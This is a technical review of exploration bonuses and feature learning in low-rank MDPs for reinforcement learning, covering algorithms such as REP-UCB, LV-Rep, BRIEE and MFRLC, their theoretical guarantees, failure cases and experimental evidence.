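Two pairs count as similar if they lead to similar latent values. For example, if z is one of finitely many rooms and k is 1 for identical rooms and 0 otherwise, then κ is the inner product of the two pairs' room probabilities.

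An infinite number of directions would normally make exploration hopeless, because each needs samples. The kernel prevents this through its eigenvalues τ₁ ≥ τ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much each direction contributes to k. A pair whose features lie in direction i, at the greatest length the theory allows, has a norm of

τᵢ/√(λ + Nτᵢ²)

after N samples of the same kind. If τᵢ is small, the norm is small from the start, and the agent hardly bothers to explore that direction. The data outweigh λ only where Nτᵢ² > λ. With a million samples and λ = 100, this holds for four directions if τᵢ = e⁻ⁱ and for seven if τᵢ = 1/(2i²).

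The regulariser λ has to grow with the number of directions that matter. The table gives λ for N episodes, up to constants and an additional ln(N|P|/δ) term in every row, where |P| is the number of candidate models. The last column omits logarithms.

| Eigenvalues | Example | λ | Episodes grow like |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most b are nonzero | b latent values | b ln N | 1/ε² |
| τᵢ falls like i⁻ᵇ, b > 1 | Matérn kernel | N^(1/(1+b)) | (1/ε)^(2(b+1)/(b−1)) |
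| τᵢ falls like exp(−iᵇ) | Gaussian kernel | (ln N)^(1/b) | 1/ε² |

With polynomial decay and b = 2, the number of episodes grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving ε costs 64 times as much data. With b = 5, the factor is 8. For finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, the bound is of order Cb³A²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where C limits the size of the second factor p(s′|·). If b = d and C is of order d, this has the same d⁴A² as REP-UCB. (Ren and colleagues cap the bonus at 2 while allowing rewards of up to 1 at every step. The proof of near-optimism would then need a cap proportional to 1/(1 − γ), unless one rescales the rewards.)

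LV-Rep rolls in with the previous policy and then takes two random actions, as REP-UCB does, and its theorem is the closest of these to a direct extension of REP-UCB's. Its practical version uses a cruder bonus, which approximates κ with random features computed from sampled latent values, so the same state-action pair can get different features each time the agent evaluates it. The printed formula also lacks the square root. After 100 samples in one direction, the bonus would be about 0.01α instead of 0.1α, so it falls faster than the model error it is supposed to cover.

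### Features from Gaussian noise

SPEDE needs no special objective because it assumes that s′ = f(s, a) + Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood is then −‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so maximum likelihood is ordinary least-squares regression. Any fitted function f̂ gives a proper probability distribution. The model's error at a state-action pair (s, a) is at most 0.8‖f̂(s, a) − f(s, a)‖/σ, so if the regression has small squared error, the model's squared error is also small.

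Ren and colleagues then get the features from a fixed formula. Each coordinate is √2 cos(ωᵀf̂(s, a) + b), with ω drawn from a Gaussian distribution and b uniformly from 0 to 2π. Averaged over these draws, the similarity of two pairs is

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖f̂(x) − f̂(y)‖²/(2σ²)).

It is 0.61 if the predicted next states are one standard deviation apart and 0.01 if they are three apart. The same approach works for Laplace and Cauchy noise, with different formulas.

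One could put this κ into the kernel form of the bonus, but SPEDE's theorem wouldn't cover the result because it is about Thompson sampling. Zhang and colleagues identify the obstacle that Gaussian noise alone doesn't limit the length of μ. In a room of 10 by 10 metres with σ = 10 centimetres, the squared length of ∫ μ(s′) ds′ is about 100/(2π × 0.01), or 1,600, compared with a limit of 10 for a model with d = 10. This number grows as the noise decreases, and α has to grow with it.

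LV-Rep may offer a way around this. Gao and colleagues note that a Gaussian environment is also a latent-variable model, in which half the noise variance is added between (s, a) and z and half between z and s′. LV-Rep's theorem would then cover a bonus for such an environment if the theorem's conditions on the kernel hold, including a bounded latent space.

### Learning features without a transition model

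MOFFLE and BRIEE, a 2022 algorithm for block MDPs, learn φ̂ without μ̂. They rely on the fact that in a low-rank MDP the expected value of any function g of the next state is linear in φ*(s, a). A good map should therefore allow accurate linear predictions of many such functions. For a class of test functions g, the minimax objective in MOFFLE is

min over φ, max over g of {min_w E[(φᵀw − g(s′))²] − min_φ̃,w̃ E[(φ̃ᵀw̃ − g(s′))²]}.

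The inner minimum over w measures how well φ predicts g. The subtracted term is the error of the best candidate map for the same g. Without it, the maximum would select the noisiest function. For example, if g(s′) is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does, even the best possible prediction has an expected squared error of 0.25.

This objective involves no probability distribution over next states, so nothing has to sum to 1. However, it requires a nested optimisation that Ren and colleagues, in their papers on SPEDE and LV-Rep, consider hard to implement. The test functions also have to include every value function that the agent might need to predict while planning. These value functions contain the bonus, which depends on the learned map.

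The regression implies a model even though there is no μ̂. To predict g at a pair x, it sums the observed values g(s′ᵢ) with weights φ̂(x)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂(xᵢ). In a block MDP the features are one-hot, so all samples with the same latent state and action as x get the same positive weight, and the weights sum to almost 1. In general, weights can be negative. Suppose the data contain one sample with features (1, 0) and another with (0.5, 0.5). Ignoring regularisation, the prediction at (0, 1) gives the first sample's next state a weight of −1 and the second's a weight of 2. An agent that plans with such weights can overestimate values badly.

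This helps explain why BRIEE has a guarantee for its bonus in block MDPs, while general low-rank MDPs need additional work. MOFFLE avoids the issue by exploring with a policy cover instead of a bonus. MFRLC combines minimax features with a bonus in low-rank MDPs, but at the slower rate.

The Spectral Bellman Method (2025) also does without a transition model, but it starts from value functions. Suppose that the Bellman update of every linear function φᵀθ is again linear, say φᵀθ′. If the weights θ come from some distribution, the updated values at two pairs x and y have an average product of

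φ(x)ᵀE[θ′θ′ᵀ]φ(y).

How Bellman updates vary together is thus tied to the geometry of the features, and the method trains φ to match it. The covariance matrix of such features shows how well the data cover the directions in which value functions differ, which is a good reason to use it for exploration. However, the identity assumes that Bellman updates are exactly linear in φ. It doesn't bound the error of a map learned from limited data, and the one-step-back inequality can't be applied without a model of the form μ̂ᵀφ̂.

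### Which bonuses have a theorem

| Method | Feature learning | Guarantee for the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | contrastive | only with infinitely many decoys |
| SPEDER | squared error | only with a valid fitted model and, for discrete states, at most d² of them |
| LV-Rep | ELBO | yes, if q can represent every posterior and the kernel conditions hold |
| SPEDE | regression with Gaussian noise | none; the theorem covers Thompson sampling |
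| BRIEE | minimax | yes, in block MDPs |
| MOFFLE | minimax | none; explores with a policy cover |
| MFRLC | minimax | yes, for deployment regret |
| Spectral Bellman Method | Bellman updates | motivation only |

Gao and colleagues state a single theorem that covers linear, latent-variable and energy-based models. In an energy-based model, P(s′|s, a) is proportional to exp(φ(s, a)ᵀν(s′)). Diff-SR, one of the methods they review, trains this model by matching the gradient of ln P with respect to s′. The normalising factor depends only on (s, a), so it drops out of this gradient.

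According to the theorem, a polynomial number of episodes is enough to find a policy within ε of optimal. But its proof comes from LV-Rep, where the agent in effect maximises the likelihood. Gao and colleagues give no such error bound for gradient matching or for contrastive learning with finitely many decoys. In their energy-based implementations, the loss for the value function also trains the layers that turn the energy network's output into features. The features that predict values are then no longer the transition model's, so although the theorem motivates these methods, they don't meet its conditions.

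The algorithm in Gao and colleagues' survey also collects data differently from REP-UCB. The agent takes every action of every episode uniformly at random. It computes a new policy πₙ in each round but never rolls in with it, so the bonus doesn't influence the data. A polynomial guarantee can't hold for this procedure, because purely random exploration can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon. The theorem makes sense only if the agent rolls in with πₙ₋₁ and then takes two random actions, as in the LV-Rep algorithm on which the proof is based.

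In the version that Gao and colleagues actually run, the agent instead follows its current policy throughout and stores every transition, and the bonus is optional. The agent explores randomly by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each action. If actions range from −1 to 1, an action at a distance of 1 from the policy's choice is about 270,000 times less likely than that choice. The importance-weighting factor, which is A for uniformly random actions, is then at least about 270,000 for any policy that prefers the distant action.

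## What happens when the assumptions fail?

The guarantees for REP-UCB and similar algorithms assume that the environment has a small rank and few actions, that the agent knows the reward, that its class of models contains the true one without being too large, and that it can plan in the model it has learned. The theorems still hold with a larger rank or more actions, though their bounds get weaker. But if the class doesn't contain the true model, the bonus can shrink to zero while the model is still wrong.

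### A class that lacks the true features

Suppose the robot stops at a junction with four exits. The left exit always leads to a room where the robot earns 1, and the right exit always leads to a room where it earns 0. Going straight always earns 0.6, and turning back earns 0. Every feature map in the agent's class gives "left" and "right" the same features, a vector of length 1 that is orthogonal to the features of all other state-action pairs.

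The random actions send the robot left about as often as right. The model has to make the same prediction for both actions, and an even mixture has the highest likelihood, so it predicts each room with probability 0.5. Its error is

f = |0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0| = 1

for both actions, however much data the agent collects. After N samples with these features, the squared errors add up to N. The proof of near-optimism needs them to stay near L, which was 20 in the running example.

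Meanwhile the bonus falls like 1/√N. The table uses REP-UCB's parameters for A = 4 and d = 10 and ignores discounting.

| Samples of "left" and "right" | Model error f | Bonus | Estimated value of going left (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1,880 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8,120 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 208,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Beyond about 8,000 samples, the agent underestimates the value of the best action, "right", and the gap grows towards 0.5. Near-optimism only permits a gap that shrinks to zero. Going straight ahead has an estimated value of 0.6, plus a bonus at least as large as the one for "right" because the agent has tried it only half as often. The agent therefore goes straight ahead in every episode and loses 0.4 each time. Subtracting the bonus wouldn't help, since the agent would still estimate the value of "right" at nearly 0.5.

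The data do not reveal the problem, because a junction where a coin flip decides the room would produce the same likelihood under every model in the class. If the class had contained one correct model that distinguishes the two actions, 100 samples would have made it about 10³⁰ times as likely as the mixture. Adding such models requires little extra data, since the requirement grows only with the logarithm of their number. In theory, then, the larger class is better when designers are unsure which features matter, at least in terms of data.

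### How large the class can be

Agarwal and colleagues demonstrate a limit to this with an environment of M states and two actions. Each episode starts in a random state, where one action leads to a reward and the other doesn't. The rewarding action varies arbitrarily from state to state. The rank is only 2, because the true features record only whether the action is the rewarding one. But an agent that has played M/2 episodes has seen at most half of the states and can only guess in the others. For some assignment of rewarding actions, its policy is at least 1/8 worse than optimal with probability at least 1/8.

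A class that covers every possible assignment contains 2^M feature maps. The logarithm of this number is about 0.69M, so the upper bounds also grow in proportion to the number of states. The agent can generalize only if the class excludes most of these assignments in advance.

An agent that has a good class of policies but no class of models can need on the order of 2ᵈ samples in a low-rank MDP, according to a 2021 result by Dann and colleagues that Uehara and colleagues cite. For d = 100, that is about 10³⁰ samples.

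Cheng and colleagues note that their results also extend to infinite classes with a bounded covering number. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters between −1 and 1, and changing each of them by up to 0.001 hardly affects its predictions. A grid with 1,000 values per parameter then covers the class, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is about 69,000, compared with 222,000 when counting all 32-bit settings. Maximum likelihood needs extra care here, because lowering a probability from 0.001 to 0 is a tiny change in the model but sends the log-likelihood of that outcome to minus infinity.

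### Environments that are almost low-rank

Few real environments have exactly low rank, so a useful theory should tolerate small errors. Whether it can depends on how one measures them.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that getting each transition probability nearly right isn't enough for sample-efficient learning. Their example is a binary tree with H levels, where the two actions at each node lead to its two children. One of the 2^(H−1) leaves has a reward of 1 and the others have none. The agent knows the whole tree except for the location of the reward, so it can only try one leaf after another.

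Suppose each node s has a random unit vector v(s). Let φ(s, a) be the vector of the child that action a leads to, and let μ(s′) = v(s′). Then μ(s′)ᵀφ(s, a) is exactly 1 for the correct child and close to 0 for every other node, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. About 5,500 dimensions keep all these errors below 0.1 for a tree with 20 levels and half a million leaves, and about 14,000 are enough for 50 levels and 560 trillion leaves. The features reproduce every entry of the transition matrix almost correctly, but they contain no information about where the reward is.

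Du and colleagues prove that errors of order √(H/d) per entry can make the number of episodes needed exponential in H. Randomly chosen features almost always produce such a case.

The entrywise errors are small individually, but with 20 levels and 5,500 dimensions, their absolute values sum to more than 5,000 over all the leaves. For two probability distributions, the absolute differences sum to at most 2. Du and colleagues point out that if the total variation error is small, earlier algorithms for known features still work with a polynomial amount of data. *Overcoming the Long Horizon Barrier for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also extends its guarantees to approximately low-rank environments, with transition error measured in total variation, but it uses a different notion of low rank and no bonus from learned features.

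Huang and colleagues show that approximately low-rank environments are common. If the next state has a bounded, sufficiently smooth density on a bounded region, and this density fades out at the boundary, then on the order of 1/ζ² random Fourier features, up to logarithmic factors, approximate it to within ζ everywhere. Huang and colleagues leave a guarantee for Opt-AC in such environments to future work. Liu, Xiong and colleagues exclude misspecified feature classes from their theorem for MFRLC.

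A rough calculation suggests why this is difficult. Suppose the best model in the class has a total error of ξ at every pair. The squared errors over n samples then add up to about L + nξ² instead of L, so α² has to grow to roughly A(L + nξ²). If the data are spread evenly over d directions, the elliptical norm is about √(d/n), and the bonus never falls below

ξ√(Ad).

With ξ = 0.01, A = 4 and d = 10, this floor is 0.063 per step. Over ten steps the bonuses add up to 0.63, which is more than half of the maximum total reward per episode if that maximum is 1.

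Using more Fourier features wouldn't lower the floor, because their error shrinks like 1/√d, which exactly cancels the √d in the formula. A small error also requires many features. In a room of 10 by 10 metres, a density error of ζ everywhere allows a total error of up to 100ζ, so reducing the total error to 0.01 takes on the order of 10⁸ features. This theory suits environments with a few natural features and small deviations from them much better than it suits smooth environments in general.

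### Features that make only the values linear

Features that make the values approximately linear are not sufficient for efficient learning, as the tree shows. If θ is the vector of the node on the rewarding path, φ(s, a)ᵀθ is 1 for the pair that leads to this node and nearly 0 for every other pair at that level. Du and colleagues use this to show that an agent can need exponentially many episodes even if the values of all policies are linear up to an error of order √(H/d).

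Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that exactly linear optimal values are enough for sample-efficient learning when the environment is deterministic. Du and colleagues left the general case open, but Uehara and colleagues report that Weisz and colleagues (2021) later showed it can also require exponentially many samples. A still weaker assumption is that the known features can express the best policy exactly. Under this assumption, Du and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples of order min(2^H, 2^d), even if the best action beats every other by a clear margin in the linear score.

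In a low-rank MDP, the expectation of any function of the next state is linear in the features. This covers both the optimal value and the values the agent has to predict while it learns, which include its own exploration bonuses and so change in every round.

*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) studies an intermediate condition, linear Bellman completeness, under which the Bellman update of every linear function is linear. It covers linear MDPs and some standard control problems with linear dynamics. But this guarantee doesn't extend to a bonus, which isn't a linear function. Suppose the state is a number x between −1 and 1, its only feature is x, and the next state is always x/2. A linear function θx updates to (θ/2)x, which is also linear. The elliptical bonus is proportional to |x| and updates to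 a multiple of |x|, which no linear function can match.

| What the features make linear | Data needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| the expectation of every function of the next state | polynomial |
| Bellman updates of linear functions | polynomial, but with intractable algorithms in general |
| optimal values, exactly, in a deterministic environment | polynomial |
| optimal values, exactly, in general | exponential |
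| values of all policies, up to an error of order √(H/d) | exponential |
| the best policy, exactly | exponential |

Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo give an efficient algorithm for linear Bellman completeness when transitions are deterministic. It explores with barycentric spanners and needs no bonus.

The lower bounds from the tree hold even though the agent knows all the transitions, so its only difficulty is the unknown reward. REP-UCB avoids this by assuming that the reward is known. Uehara and colleagues call the extension to unknown rewards straightforward, which is true if the reward has a structure the agent can learn, such as the linearity in φ* that Liu, Xiong and colleagues require. Without any structure in the reward, even rank 1 isn't enough. If every action leads to a uniformly random state and each state has its own unknown good action, the agent has to search for the good actions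 state by state.

### Rank, non-negative rank and latent states

The smallest number of latent values that can represent an environment's transitions is the non-negative rank of its transition matrix. In some environments this is far larger than the matrix's rank, which matters for any guarantee that depends on the number of latent values. A block MDP may need even more latent states.

Agarwal and colleagues separate rank from the number of block states with a small example. From a single state, one action leads to N next states with equal probability, and the other leads to them with probabilities proportional to 1, 2, …, N. For N = 3, the two rows of the transition matrix are

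(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/6, 2/6, 3/6).

Two latent values are enough, one for each action. A block MDP, however, needs a separate latent state for every next state. Next states generated by the same latent state must have proportional columns in the transition matrix, because the latent state fixes their relative frequency whatever the agent does. Here the ratio between the rows is different in every column, so no two next states can share a latent state.

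Non-negative rank can be much larger than rank. In Agarwal and colleagues' construction, each next state is a way of pairing off n people, and each state-action pair corresponds to a group with an odd number of members. The probability of a pairing is proportional to c − 1, where c is the number of its pairs with one person inside the group and one outside. This count is linear in n(n − 1)/2 indicators, one for each possible pair of people, so with 20 people the rank is at most 191, even though there are about 655 million pairings. The non-negative rank grows exponentially with n.

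This affects algorithms that rely on non-negative features, such as MOFFLE from *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (2021). FLAMBE also has a latent-variable version, with a bound of order H¹¹A⁵z⁵/ε³ episodes, where z is the number of latent values. This bound is better than FLAMBE's general bound when z is close to d, but useless when z is exponentially larger than d.

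Reachability assumptions implicitly exclude the extreme cases. Agarwal and colleagues show that if some policy reaches each latent value with probability at least η, then z is at most dA²/η². With d = 10, A = 4 and η = 0.1, this bound is 16,000.

REP-UCB's bound depends on the ordinary rank, but the designer still has to choose the feature dimension d. A d that is too large requires more data but is otherwise safe, because the learner can pad the true features with zeros. If d is too small, the model class can't contain the true model.

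### Is planning in the learned model cheap?

REP-UCB computes the best policy in its learned model once per round. Uehara and colleagues say this takes polynomial time. Huang and colleagues, who consider a different procedure, say planning takes much more computation than evaluating a fixed policy.

Uehara and colleagues refer to FLAMBE's planner, which assumes that the agent can draw next states from the learned model. The agent treats the model as a simulated environment with known features and runs LSVI-UCB inside it. This takes about d³H⁴/ε² simulated episodes by the bound for linear MDPs, or a billion for d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1. That number is polynomial and the episodes use no real data, but they require a lot of computation for an agent that replans in every round. Drawing images from a model of the form μ̂ᵀφ̂ can also be difficult. Agarwal and colleagues suggest approximate sampling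 methods and note that their proof still holds with small sampling errors.

Huang and colleagues instead count calls to a supervised learning oracle. This subroutine returns a predictor whose expected loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best in its class. To evaluate a fixed policy, they draw a random step and a random state-action pair, simulate the policy to the end of the episode and use the total reward as the label. One regression with a tolerance of ε²/H is enough, because these labels don't depend on any earlier estimate.

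For planning, they work backward from the last step with one regression per step. The label is now the largest estimated value over the actions in the next state, so it inherits the errors of the previous regression. An average error can be A times larger at the action that the maximum selects, and up to C times larger again because the next states may follow a different distribution from the training pairs. The error of the first step is then up to

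1 + AC + (AC)² + … + (AC)^(H−1)

times the error of a single regression. With A = 4, C = 10 and H = 10, this factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

This growth is avoidable in a low-rank model because the Bellman update of any function is exactly linear in φ̂. Regression on data that cover every feature direction therefore bounds the error at every state-action pair, not just on average. Taking a maximum over actions doesn't enlarge this bound, and the errors add up from step to step instead of multiplying. This is why LSVI-UCB works inside the model. Huang and colleagues describe their figures as the best known upper bounds for these oracles and don't rule out more efficient methods.

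Their most expensive category, constrained planning, includes the intractable searches for an optimistic candidate that the bonus replaces.

### An actor–critic that evaluates policies

Opt-AC replaces the planner with a series of evaluations. It is an actor–critic method, in which a critic estimates the values of a policy and an actor uses them to improve it. In each round, the agent holds its fitted model and the bonus b̂ fixed while it builds a policy from the last step to the first.

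At step H, the policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward. At an earlier step h, the agent has already chosen the policy π for all later steps, so it only has to evaluate that policy in the model:

Q̄ₕ(s, a) = min{H − h + 1, rₕ(s, a) + b̂ₕ(s, a) + Ê[V̄ₕ₊₁(s′)]},

where V̄ₕ₊₁ is the value of following π from the next state. The policy at step h takes the action with the highest Q̄ₕ, and the agent moves on to step h − 1.

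The cap H − h + 1 limits the values to what the remaining rewards could add up to. This makes the procedure a truncated policy evaluation, so the total simulated reward is no longer a correct label. The agent therefore needs a separate regression for each later step, fitted to the pairs it reaches by simulating its fixed policy forward from the training pairs. The errors accumulate only additively because each regression is accurate on the distribution where the previous step uses it. A round takes H(H − 1)/2 regressions, or 45 for H = 10.

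If every evaluation were exact, this procedure would return the same policy as value iteration with capped values. Opt-AC therefore still plans, but it uses evaluations whose errors are easier to control. It keeps the polynomial sample bound given earlier.

This approach requires a coverage assumption. The agent must be able to draw training pairs from a distribution ρ that covers, up to a known factor C, the states that the truly optimal policy would reach in every learned model. The tolerance of each regression is τ²/H², where τ = ε/(4CAH). The table compares it with the tolerance for backward planning, using A = 4, C = 10 and ε = 0.1 for both.

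| Horizon | Opt-AC | Backward planning by regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 50 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶⁰ |

Opt-AC's tolerances are far less extreme, though still very small for a neural network. Huang and colleagues suggest a uniform ρ when the state space is bounded. This is reasonable for a robot arm described by a few angles but unworkable for camera images, because almost every uniformly random image is noise and C would be enormous.

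Opt-AC tolerates more error in the model fit. The fitted model's total log-likelihood may fall short of the maximum by an amount of order L. But this total is a sum over all samples, so the permitted gap per sample shrinks as the agent collects data. If the permitted total gap is 20 and the agent has a million samples, the average log-likelihood per sample must be within 0.00002 of the maximum.

### What regression alone cannot do

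Both approaches assume that the agent can fit the model. Rohatgi and Foster, in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, ask how powerful a learning subroutine has to be for efficient exploration, starting with block MDPs.

The weakest subroutine that Rohatgi and Foster consider, one-context regression, predicts a number from a single image when the expected number depends only on the image's latent state. Estimating value functions requires this kind of regression. Earlier work showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some classes of decoders no efficient algorithm can explore using this subroutine alone. Two-context regression predicts a number from two images and their latent states. Rohatgi and Foster prove that it is sufficient for reward-free exploration and, under a mild condition on the class, necessary.

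The agent learns a sufficient representation through a recognition task like the one in contrastive learning. It labels real pairs of consecutive images 1 and artificial pairs 0, then trains a predictor to tell them apart. It uses the predictor to group images that are equally likely to follow the same situations, and rewards itself for reaching each group.

To show necessity, Rohatgi and Foster turn any regression problem into an exploration problem. Given two images and a label y of 0 or 1, they simulate an episode that starts with the first image. The agent's action is a number a between 0 and 1. The episode continues to the second image with probability 1 − (a − y)² and otherwise ends in a dummy state. If y is 1 in 70% of cases, the agent reaches the second image with probability 0.79 by choosing 0.7 and with probability 0.75 by choosing 0.5. An agent that reaches a latent state as often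 as possible has therefore learned to predict the labels of the pairs that end there, and combining its policies for all the latent states gives a predictor for every pair.

One-context regression is enough in block MDPs if the agent can reset the environment to any image it has already seen. Such resets are often possible in a simulator but not for a robot in a building. The agent returns to the same image repeatedly, tries its actions and learns to predict where a given next image came from. Because the starting images are fixed, the predictor needs only that next image as input.

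In general low-rank MDPs, Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding regression is insufficient even with resets. The predictor must estimate the probability of reaching a next state from one starting state-action pair, divided by the sum of the probabilities of reaching it from every starting pair. In a block MDP, this ratio depends only on the latent state of the next image, so it belongs to the class of functions the agent can learn. In a low-rank MDP, the ratio is one linear function of μ*(s′) divided by another, so it is generally not linear in μ*(s′).

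This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' claim that Opt-AC needs only supervised learning, because their subroutine is much stronger than Rohatgi and Foster's regression. It has to find a nearly best member of any class they specify, which includes fitting φ and μ jointly by maximum likelihood. Rohatgi and Foster's regression may return any accurate predictor, and it has to work only on data that fit its assumptions. For many classes, finding the best member is NP-hard even though accurate prediction may not be. So the polynomial running times of REP-UCB, FLAMBE and Opt-AC depend on a model-fitting step that may be intractable.

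## Do the bonuses help in experiments?

Experiments give good evidence that features learned from transitions help an agent, but much weaker evidence that adding an elliptical bonus computed from those features helps further. Only one of the control-task studies below compares the same agent with and without the bonus, and it finds a clear gain on one of six tasks. Most of the implementations also use a different feature learner, bonus size or data collection method from the one the theorems assume, so the theorems don't cover them.

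### Combination locks

Researchers often test exploration on a combination lock. At each step, only one action takes the agent further into the lock. Any other action sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode, and the only substantial reward comes after the last step. With ten actions and 100 steps, an agent that acts at random opens the lock on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ episodes. But an agent that can return to the furthest point it has reached, and try each action there, needs about ten attempts per step, or 1,000 in total.

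An elliptical bonus should produce the second kind of behavior. When the agent first gets one step further, it has almost no data there, so the bonus is large and the agent plans a route back. The features matter because the agent receives a noisy observation instead of its position in the lock, and has to learn which observations come from the same position.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) designed BRIEE for problems of this kind. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs*, they tested it on locks with ten actions and up to 100 steps. Each step has two good latent states, which require different actions, and one dead end. BRIEE needed fewer episodes than HOMER, an earlier algorithm that learns a decoder and explores with a policy cover instead of a bonus. BRIEE also beat standard deep reinforcement learning methods.

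This is the closest match between theory and experiment, since these locks are block MDPs, the setting BRIEE's theorem covers. The comparison with HOMER doesn't isolate the bonus, because the two algorithms also learn their features differently. Still, random actions have almost no chance of opening a 100-step lock, and the bonus is BRIEE's main way of reaching the later steps.

### A lock with a safety constraint

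Liu and colleagues built a visual lock with a safety constraint to test MFRLC. The agent sees an 84 × 84 pixel image with eight channels and chooses between three actions. "Forward" moves it one position along a chain, "stay" does nothing, and "hazard" has a cost of 1. After "hazard", the agent fails permanently with probability 0.15 and otherwise moves back one position. Reaching the end of the chain gives a reward of 1. This requires moving forward at every step of the episode, so a single "stay" makes it impossible. The expected total cost must stay below 1.

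This lock is easy in some ways. The right action is "forward" at every position, so the agent doesn't have to learn a different action for each one. The images show a bright spot whose location reveals the agent's position, with only moderate noise. Always going forward carries no penalty, so the constraint doesn't conflict with the reward.

The baselines were BRIEE and HOMER, each with an added penalty for cost, and two policy-gradient methods for constrained problems, CPO and LAG-PG. Every result is an average over five seeds. The last column gives the chance that a uniformly random agent opens the lock in one episode.

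| Steps | Actions | MFRLC | BRIEE | HOMER | Random success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | nearly 1 | about 0.4 | about 0.8 | 1 in 729 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 1 in 6,561 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.57 | 0.11 | not run | 1 in 15,625 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.02 | not run | not run | 1 in 531,441 |

CPO and LAG-PG earned almost no reward in any setting where they were tested. In the six-step lock with three actions, MFRLC was the only method to get close to the maximum reward while meeting the constraint.

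The first row shows the level each method reached on its learning curve. The other rows show the best iteration of each run, where an iteration is a batch of 48 episodes. This measure is generous because a run that succeeds briefly and then fails still scores high. For the eight-step lock, Liu and colleagues estimate MFRLC's total regret as 15,382 over 15,552 episodes. A perfect agent earns 1 per episode, so this leaves an average of 170 successes per run, about 1% of the episodes. At a success rate of 0.69, five of the 324 iterations would produce nearly all of those successes.

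(They give the regret a standard error of 942, which can't be right. No run can lose more than 15,552, and with five runs averaging 15,382 the standard error can't exceed 170.)

MFRLC's lead over BRIEE at eight steps is also uncertain. The difference is 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.14. Its lead in the lock with five actions is more convincing, at 0.46 with a standard error of 0.20.

If the bonus worked in this lock, the difficulty should grow roughly with the number of actions times the number of steps, since the agent would only have to find one right action at a time. That product rises by a fifth, from 30 for the lock with six steps and five actions to 36 for the one with twelve steps and three actions, but MFRLC's reward falls from 0.57 to 0.02. The chance of random success falls by a factor of 34, which fits the drop in reward much better. In the eight-step lock, a random agent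 would succeed two or three times in 15,552 episodes, so MFRLC could have found the reward there by luck and then learned to repeat the successful actions.

On the longer, twelve-step lock, MFRLC's best reward was 0.02, or one success in a batch of 48. A random agent would succeed far less often, so MFRLC seems to have learned something about the lock, but not enough to open it reliably within the training budget.

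Liu and colleagues don't report a run without the bonus. Their modified version of BRIEE uses the same kind of contrastive feature learner as MFRLC and also plans with a bonus, so the gap between the two methods can't be used to measure the effect of either the feature learner or the bonus. The gap more likely comes from how the methods handle cost. MFRLC estimates reward and cost separately, while the modified BRIEE learns only a combined value and has to infer the cost from it.

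The modified HOMER also differs considerably from the original. It learns from temporal-difference targets, updating each value estimate using the estimate at the next step, whereas the original builds policy covers one step at a time. The modified version's failure at eight steps is therefore weak evidence about how well the published algorithm works.

The experiments replace MFRLC's minimax search with contrastive learning, which Liu and colleagues say the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover. The theorem also uses a bonus coefficient of order dH, which is 384 for 64 features and six steps. If the agent had 60,000 samples, the size of its replay buffer, spread evenly over the 64 directions, the bonus would be about 12.5 everywhere, more than twice the cap of 6 on the estimated values. Every action would then look equally good, and the agent would act at random. A useful coefficient has to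 be much smaller, but the published list of hyperparameters doesn't include the one used.

Even with the right feature learner and coefficient, the theorem would give no useful guarantee for runs of this length. With all unspecified constants set to 1, its regret bound for the six-step lock exceeds the number of episodes until about 4.5 × 10²⁶ episodes.

### Learned features without a bonus

Most experiments with these feature learners use simulated robots that have to walk, balance or reach for a target. The robots usually receive some reward at every step, so these tasks depend much less on exploration than a combination lock task does.

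Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison, on the DeepMind Control Suite. The comparison covered 27 tasks in which the agent receives measurements such as joint positions and velocities, and eight in which it receives only images. They tested SPEDER, LV-Rep, Diff-SR and CTRL-SR, a variant of CTRL that uses an energy-based model. All four build on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Each method used the same settings across tasks and ran with five seeds for a million frames.

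On tasks where the agent observes measurements rather than images, all four methods beat plain TD3 on average. The gains were largest for simulated humanoids and simulated dogs, whose observations contain 223 measurements each. On these tasks, TD3 and a similar algorithm, soft actor–critic (SAC), sometimes learned almost nothing. Diff-SR and CTRL-SR did best, followed by LV-Rep and then SPEDER. On tasks with images, Diff-SR and CTRL-SR did about as well as the leading model-based methods, Dreamer-V3 and TDMPC2, and took much less computing time to train.

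In all of these experiments, the agents explored only by adding random noise to their actions, with no elliptical bonus. The gains must therefore come from better value estimates or easier training.

The experiments don't fully isolate even the benefit of the features. Three of the four methods use networks with residual connections, which Gao and colleagues say they adopted because such networks train better, while the TD3 baseline uses an ordinary network. This difference could explain some of the improvement. TD7 is arguably the fairest baseline because it also learns features by predicting what happens next, and it did no better than TD3 overall.

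In their ablations, CTRL-SR got much worse without the noise that makes its decoy states harder to recognize, which supports the concern that contrastive learning fails when decoys are too easy. SPEDER, Diff-SR and CTRL-SR all improved when the value function's loss also trained the features. In an exact low-rank MDP, features that predict transitions perfectly would already be sufficient for every value function, so the improvement suggests that the learned features had left out something useful. But training the features this way conflicts with adding a bonus, which needs features that belong to the transition model.

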